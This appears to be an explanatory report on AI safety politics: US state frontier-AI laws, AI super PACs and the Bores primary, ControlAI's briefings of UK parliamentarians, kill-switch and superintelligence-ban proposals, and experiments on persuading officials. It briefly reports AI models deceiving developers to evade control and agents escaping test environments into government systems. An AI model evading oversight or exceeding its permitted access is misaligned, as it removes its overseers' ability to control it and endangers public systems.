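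SB 53 covers loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. That covers the situation in *AI 2027*, where the dangerous system does research for its developer long before the public can use it.

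The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and the best-known dispute about them began within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so capable of hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Such disputes are likely under a law that enforces companies' own promises, because vague promises are hard to break. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large".

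### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. State Assembly member Alex Bores, a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes.

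As passed, RAISE was closer to SB 1047. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, advertised against New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's law more closely. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared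 with 15 days in California. They also gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

In both states, a majority of legislators voted for a bill that would have given the state the power to stop a dangerous release, and the governor removed that power. Governors have to answer for the state's whole economy, and companies that fail to persuade the legislature have only the governor left to persuade.

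### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress for preemption, a federal rule overriding state laws on the same matter. The idea has some merit, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies most. But without a federal safety law, preemption would remove state rules without replacing them.

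In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tied the ban to federal money for broadband to satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, worried that the ban would block laws protecting children and musicians, including one in her state of Tennessee. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. State laws on frontier models survived largely because the ban threatened so many other, more popular laws. That autumn, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

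On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome, and put some broadband money at risk for states that had them. Trump also asked advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so companies still had to obey SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervened. Hochul signed RAISE about a week later.

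### The super PACs

By then the industry was preparing to influence who sat in Congress. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

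The opposing network, Public First, belongs to the non-profit Public First Action. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It opposes preemption unless Congress also passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

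Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the organisation could not use either donation to influence elections. This restriction has limited practical effect, because a donation that pays for public education lets the organisation spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

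So the money on both sides came partly from companies that compete with each other. Anthropic says it wants rules that would bind it too. In July it wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough, and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power is close to the one over releases that California and New York had given up.

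The networks modeled themselves on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Leading the Future spent about $8 million on its campaign against Bores, so even its planned $125 million would pay for only about fifteen campaigns of that size. The United States has 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators, so a super PAC can influence most of them only if they notice these campaigns and fear becoming targets themselves.

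### The campaign against Alex Bores

In October 2025 Bores announced he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary wins the seat. Leading the Future soon chose Bores as its first target. Politico described the aim as hurting him so badly that other politicians would avoid AI regulation.

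The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked, before he entered politics, at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the federal immigration enforcement agency. He said he had left because he disagreed with that contract. Palantir was a more damaging subject among Democratic voters in Manhattan than RAISE, which requires AI companies to publish safety plans, and the choice suggests that Leading the Future did not expect to win an argument about the law.

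Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two networks together, which was 42 percent of what they spent on primaries nationwide. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, promised another $3.5 million to support Bores.

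Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future could now point to a defeated opponent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and was likely to support regulation too. It is also unclear whether the money decided the race. Super PACs spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, and Lasher had strong local support.

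The attacks also brought in money for the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the campaign "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he had an obvious reason to say so after losing. In June, while he was under attack, New York's legislature passed two more bills he had co-sponsored, one to halt new data centres for a year and one to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen for pathogens. Hochul had not signed the data-centre bill by the time of the primary.

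### What the midterms show about deterrence

After the primaries the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

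In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

The win rates that super PACs report can mislead, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money spent against him.

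*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But cryptocurrency companies provided about two-thirds of the $250 million, so these figures are weaker evidence about AI money.

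They are also weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking the money, because the Democrats won control of Congress in a landslide and many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reported that the Democrats had gained at least seven Senate seats, and cited NBC's projection that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. Stan notes that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by *either* AI network lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safeguards, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

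The candidates' behaviour is better evidence about deterrence. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and credits the message with helping Democrats win, but its count cannot show that. Campaigns do test their messages before paying to broadcast them, though, and these candidates evidently thought criticizing the industry was worth the risk of becoming its next target. State legislators also carried on, and Anthropic mentioned in July that several states had recently passed transparency laws for AI developers.

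Election results can't show how many legislators decided not to introduce a bill because of what happened to Bores, since those decisions leave no record. Measuring this effect would require comparing similar legislators who did and did not expect to become targets, and the threat wasn't assigned at random. RAISE shows how hard it is to isolate the super PAC's influence. Hochul weakened the bill four months after Leading the Future started, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before the super PAC existed, so ordinary lobbying and concern for each state's economy could explain both decisions.

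The advertisements also give the new Congress little guidance about extinction risk. Of the advertisements Tech Oversight found, most linked technology companies to the cost of living, data centres or political corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself. A member who won by promising lower electricity bills can keep that promise by restricting data centres or making their owners pay more. Voters did not ask most members what a company should do if its model starts to evade control.

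## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a small campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, briefs members of the UK Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on the risk of extinction from AI, then asks them to sign a statement that contains the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. ControlAI and its supporters in Parliament went on to propose an emergency power to shut down AI systems and a criminal ban on superintelligence, but the government rejected both.

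### From a cold email to a signature

The fullest account of the meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI who briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures.

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI also wrote to parliamentarians it had no connection with, and more agreed to meet than expected. The advisers write again when nobody answers, because a busy member may not have seen the first message. Two advisers usually give each briefing, which takes about 45 minutes. They ask the parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement and introduce them to a colleague. Later they ask signatories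 to speak publicly or propose a change in the law.

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps science and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

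The statement is easier to sign than its subject suggests, because its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said and it does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. A cautious MP can sign it without personally expecting AI to kill everyone. A signature is therefore good evidence that an MP publicly supports regulation, but weaker evidence that they believe AI poses an extinction risk.

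### Labour's promise of binding rules

The promise in the statement was one the Labour Party made in its manifesto for the 2024 election, to introduce binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Labour won, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, included a commitment to seek suitable legislation, but no such bill followed.

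Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But when an MP asked in May 2026 what the government would do about AI as an existential risk, the minister who replied pointed to existing regulations on the use of AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes was still asking the government for its view of the case for an AI bill, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

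The broken promise made it easier for Labour MPs to sign ControlAI's statement, because asking the government to carry out its own manifesto is much less awkward than opposing the government.

### What the advisers learned

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking ChatGPT for help with tasks such as writing a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Many parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask basic questions. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits but that they seldom heard from anyone about the risks.

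When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it. ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed within about a year and a half. A milder text might have attracted more signatures, so it isn't clear whether the word helped.

The advisers quote the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement rather than present the extinction claim as their own. They also hand over the list of signatories, and some parliamentarians react to the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). García Martínez found that this turns the conversation to why the people building the technology are worried. If a parliamentarian suspects company heads of exaggerating to attract investment, the advisers mention Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and employees who risked their equity to speak out.

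The advisers also look for explanations that a parliamentarian can repeat to constituents. One is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from data, and its developers cannot easily read what it has learned. Another compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show in advance that they are safe. The advisers bring opinion polls too. In one by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov, 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

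Some objections came from unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for". A staffer considered ChatGPT good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others felt defeated from the start because governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet. Party affiliation made less difference than the advisers had expected. Halfway through an explanation, one parliamentarian asked what they were supposed to do about it, so the advisers now suggest next steps earlier in the meeting.

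These are a campaigner's impressions, but García Martínez allowed for parliamentarians' politeness. They rarely tell a visitor that a meeting has wasted their time, so ControlAI judged its meetings by what people did afterwards, such as signing, making introductions or hosting an event.

### The figures to May 2026

An assessment co-written by lgonza for the Effective Altruism Forum gives the campaign's figures to 5 May 2026. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. It had 9 to 15 employees, about three of whom worked full-time on British parliamentarians. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5 percent signed. In May 2025, García Martínez had put the success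 rate at one in three.

Both of the assessment's authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose this and invite criticism, but their figures come from ControlAI's reports, website and staff.

The success rate leaves out everyone who ignored or declined an invitation. People who agree to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than their colleagues, so ControlAI could not expect the same rate with the rest of Parliament. Some would also have signed without a meeting. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different politician who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5 percent would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting started.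 To measure the effect of the briefings, ControlAI would have to choose at random whom to brief, as researchers have done in field experiments.

Messages from the public contributed little by comparison. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which the assessment credits with 5 to 10 signatures.

The assessment also gives ControlAI's reach as 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. This figure is too high because it divides all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses at Westminster, and 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. The Westminster share is 93 out of 1,400, or about 6.6 percent. In the Commons, where a government needs its majority, about 7 percent of the 650 MPs had signed.

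### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The corrected share weakens one of the comparisons. A pledge organised by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign reached 6.8 percent of local councillors in two months, slightly more than ControlAI's share of Westminster. Counting only MPs makes a bigger difference.

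| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

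On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour did, and much more slowly than the other two. Its rate may also be overstated, because the assessment counts from December 2024, while ControlAI has also dated its first briefings to September 2024. Counting from September would lower the rate to about 28 MPs a year.

The other campaigns had large advantages, though. Before the People's Pledge started, polling showed that 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over 100 staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. MPs could support the Big Ask just by signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. According to the assessment, only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI when ControlAI began. Given these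 differences, ControlAI's three advisers did very well to recruit MPs as quickly as an established climate campaign, on a subject most MPs had barely heard of.

The Big Ask is the more useful comparison for what happens after people sign. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. By May 2026 ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for about 18 months, and no minister had announced a bill.

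### Two debates in the Lords

Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". According to Parallel Parliament, he asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned that autonomous systems might evade human oversight.

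Lord Hunt opened the second debate, on 29 January, and named ControlAI as part of a growing coalition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the week before that he would support a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in. Lord Hunt told the government to "take him at his word", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

In the same debate Baroness Foster criticised the government for a "wait and see" approach. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she described superintelligence as systems capable of outsmarting experts, "compromising our national security and upending international stability". An amendment that ControlAI helped to draft used nearly the same words two months later. The resemblance suggests that her speech drew on ControlAI's briefings, as García Martínez intended when looking for lines that parliamentarians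 could repeat. Such a speech may therefore reflect a good briefing as much as the speaker's own judgement.

### The emergency shutdown amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled the amendment on 18 March 2026. It would have added a clause to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services and data centres. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) MPs co-sponsored the amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that it could have given superintelligence its first legal definition.

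The text, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed ministers to take a "last-resort" power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it. To use the power, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised an important computer network;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to the problem;
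- the result was reasonably likely to be a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have challenged it in the High Court. Every six months, the government would have reported on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligence.

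The power covered only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services, and it applied only after damage to a network had begun. Read literally, it would not have let a minister stop a model that a company was using only for its own research, like the dangerous system in *AI 2027*.

MPs discussed the amendment on 16 June. Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, shows that Sobel argued for it but did not ask for a vote. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. The Commons passed the bill the same day without Sobel's amendment. MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them by margins of between 84 and 178 votes,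 according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so Sobel's would almost certainly have lost too.

TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power when the bill reached the Lords. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government rejected this too, because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries developed the same thing. This is a serious objection to the idea that Britain could prevent extinction by itself. It is less convincing against the amendment's narrower purpose, because a British minister could usefully switch off a system that was attacking British hospitals from a British data centre.

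### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill meant to answer the objection about other countries. It would ban superintelligence in the UK and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, which is one introduced by a member who is not a minister, and few of these become law.

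ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, defines superintelligence by its power over the state. It means an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition would not go out of date as training methods improved. But nobody could safely find out whether a system met it by building one and watching what happened. The draft therefore also restricts what a developer would need along the way:

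- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to record who used their chips, how much and for what purpose.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without real human direction.
- **Automated AI research.** The draft bans AI systems from doing AI research with substantial autonomy, which would rule out recursive self-improvement.

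Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Inspectors could enter its premises and test its systems. If an AI system's skills came close to a dangerous level, the home secretary could halt work on it for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

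The draft applies only to work that takes place at least partly in the UK. It would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London but not a company that trained its models entirely in the United States. The treaty is supposed to deal with work done entirely outside the UK, and ministers would have to hold an international meeting about the risks at least twice a year.

The draft would also affect much more than a hypothetical future system. It treats work designed to materially improve one of the listed skills as helping to develop superintelligence. A British security firm that trained an AI agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks by breaking into them might therefore commit the offence that carries a life sentence. The ban on automated research would probably prohibit some of what leading AI companies already do. Supporters may want this, but it goes much further than the statement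 that 125 parliamentarians signed.

Sobel presented the bill mainly as a matter of sovereignty and national security. "We need to take back control," he told MPs, using the slogan of the Brexit campaign. He also mentioned extinction in a PoliticsHome article announcing the bill, and described a superintelligent system as a threat in its own right that would endanger even the country that built it.

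The government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If nearly all of them had signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were willing to move from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. That would be strong evidence that many of them meant what they had signed.

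### What the government did instead

In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Four days after that article, Narayan (2026) acknowledged in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He announced a specialist capability to respond to such incidents and said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks.

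On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. A clause tabled that month may go further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

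ControlAI had spent months asking for powers over dangerous AI in this same bill, so it may have influenced these measures. But ministers also had more immediate reasons to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system and of a legal power to examine models. ControlAI's campaign had produced a detailed proposal for a power to stop dangerous systems eight months before the committee's report.

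The campaign has twice reached the fourth of the six steps from persuasion to policy, which is drafted text. The government's October measures may take part of the campaign's agenda further, but they deal with cyber-attacks and misbehaving agents, and none of them would stop a company from trying to build superintelligence.

### Who meets the ministers

The government was the obstacle, because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and can usually rely on a majority in the Commons. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers and peers, while AI companies concentrated on ministers. lgonza and the co-author searched official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

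The technology department alone held 314 such meetings, or about five a week. Industry participants there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, more than the 28 that all non-industry participants had combined.

The contrast between 530 and one exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage. More than 50 organisations shared the 530 meetings, about ten each on average, and ControlAI had chosen to spend its time on other people. Some of the meetings must have been about ordinary business, such as data centres or public contracts, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But the disclosures leave out special advisers, informal contacts and much of the work of companies' own lobbyists, so the industry had more access than the count suggests. The figures show that ministers heard about AI mostly from people with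 a commercial interest in it, and some backbenchers told García Martínez that the same was true of them. The figures cannot show that any meeting changed a decision.

### Briefings in Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress (about 3 percent) and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers the British bill alongside an American one.

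## Experiments on persuading officials and the public

ControlAI reports that 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not yet support its campaign signed after a briefing, but nobody knows how many would have signed anyway. Field experiments can answer such questions. Researchers randomly choose which people or offices on a list get a briefing, a phone call or a news story, then compare what the groups do next. Because the groups differ only by chance beforehand, a later difference too large to be luck must come from the briefing, call or story.

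Economists and political scientists have run persuasion experiments on mayors, state legislators and congressional offices. Most of the experiments concerned modest policies, such as tax letters, measures against school bullying and help for veterans. These issues differ greatly from extinction by AI, but the experiments are still the best evidence on when officials change what they do.

### Research briefings for Brazilian mayors

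Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether a briefing could change what Brazilian towns do. They worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which was holding a convention in the capital. They invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from the 1,818 who had confirmed they would come, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding taxpayers to pay. A presenter described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, and the mayors took home a printed summary.

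Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in the towns whether they sent reminder letters. Of the towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. But only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation campaign raised adoption by about 4 points across all the invited towns (0.379 × 10 = 3.8).

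The session may have worked for reasons other than the research. It told some mayors that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation from a trusted association might have had the same effect without any evidence. Hjort and colleagues checked whether the session had simply made mayors think more about tax, and found no rise in the use of another common policy, financial rewards for paying tax.

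In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies. Those who saw a result moved their guesses towards it, and moved further if the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their guesses. Anyone who briefs officials on extinction will lack the kind of evidence these officials valued most, because there can be no large trial of the policy somewhere else.

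### Briefings and lobbying in state legislatures

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) measured the effect of briefings in a US state legislature. A staffer for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 pending bills on veterans. Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills they were not briefed on and 13.5 percent of those they were, an increase of more than 60 percent.

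One of the bills contained a drafting error, and legislators whose briefing pointed it out were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators were listening to the content and not just doing the staffer a favour. The briefings mostly moved legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, and did not win over those who were unlikely to. They therefore turned sympathy into public support and widened the gap between the two sides.

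The effect also spread between colleagues. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) explains that legislators take cues from one another. Sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80 percent of the effect of a briefing, though only on bills that reached the floor. ControlAI relies on the same kind of influence when it asks each parliamentarian for an introduction to a colleague.

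*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) then tested whether lobbyists could do what the staffer had done. The researchers returned to the same legislature with a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans and knew many of its members. He briefed some legislators face to face, while the caucus staffer gave others the same information.

The other three experiments took place in a northern state. In 2016 and again in 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. For each legislator, one of the two items, chosen at random, came with a one-page research report. In 2018 the president of a trade association of colleges emailed a random half of the legislators about student aid and did not contact the other half.

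| Who gave the information | What counted as success | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors' association, Brazil | Town sends reminder letters | 32% | about 42% |
| Caucus staffer, first trial | Cosponsoring a bill | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Caucus staffer, second trial | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Veterans' advocate | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Supportive tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
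| College lobbyist, 2017 | Supportive tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Supportive tweet | 0% | 0% |

The staffer's second result is weaker than it looks because, by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills more often than the rest. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. They still describe the staffer as influential, but that conclusion is based mainly on the first trial. The advocate's adjusted effect is a loss of 1.2 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 3, which rules out a gain as large as the staffer's in the first trial.

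The three email experiments provide less evidence about lobbying in general. Almost no legislators tweeted in any group, and in 2016 and 2017 every legislator got the lobbyist's request, so those two trials tested only the effect of adding a research report.

### Why some briefings worked

Reminder letters are cheap, trials had already shown that they work, nobody organises against them, and a mayor can introduce them without anyone else's approval. Each of these facts makes it easier for a mayor to act on a briefing. By contrast, a legislator who hears a good case for a contested law still has to consider the party, the donors and the cost, and one more supporter rarely decides whether the law passes.

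But the policy cannot explain why the veterans' advocate did worse than the staffer in the earlier trial, because both spoke about the same kind of bill in the same building. The most likely explanation is who was speaking. Legislators expect an advocate to leave out a bill's drawbacks, whereas the staffer worked for both parties and had told them when a bill had flaws.

Camp and colleagues suggest that expertise has more influence while people are still deciding what a bill should contain, and the lobbyists in these experiments turned up after the bills had been written. That fits the history of the compute threshold, where researchers supplied a definition before governments had written their rules. The setting also mattered in another team's experiment that Camp and colleagues describe. Lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the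 lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

Officials often don't act on good evidence, even when the policy is cheap. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 67 departments in American cities had tested new versions of their letters and emails to residents. The cities adopted only 27 percent of the new versions. They adopted 30 percent of those that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had done nothing or made things worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group of 118 experts had expected the evidence to affect adoption much more.

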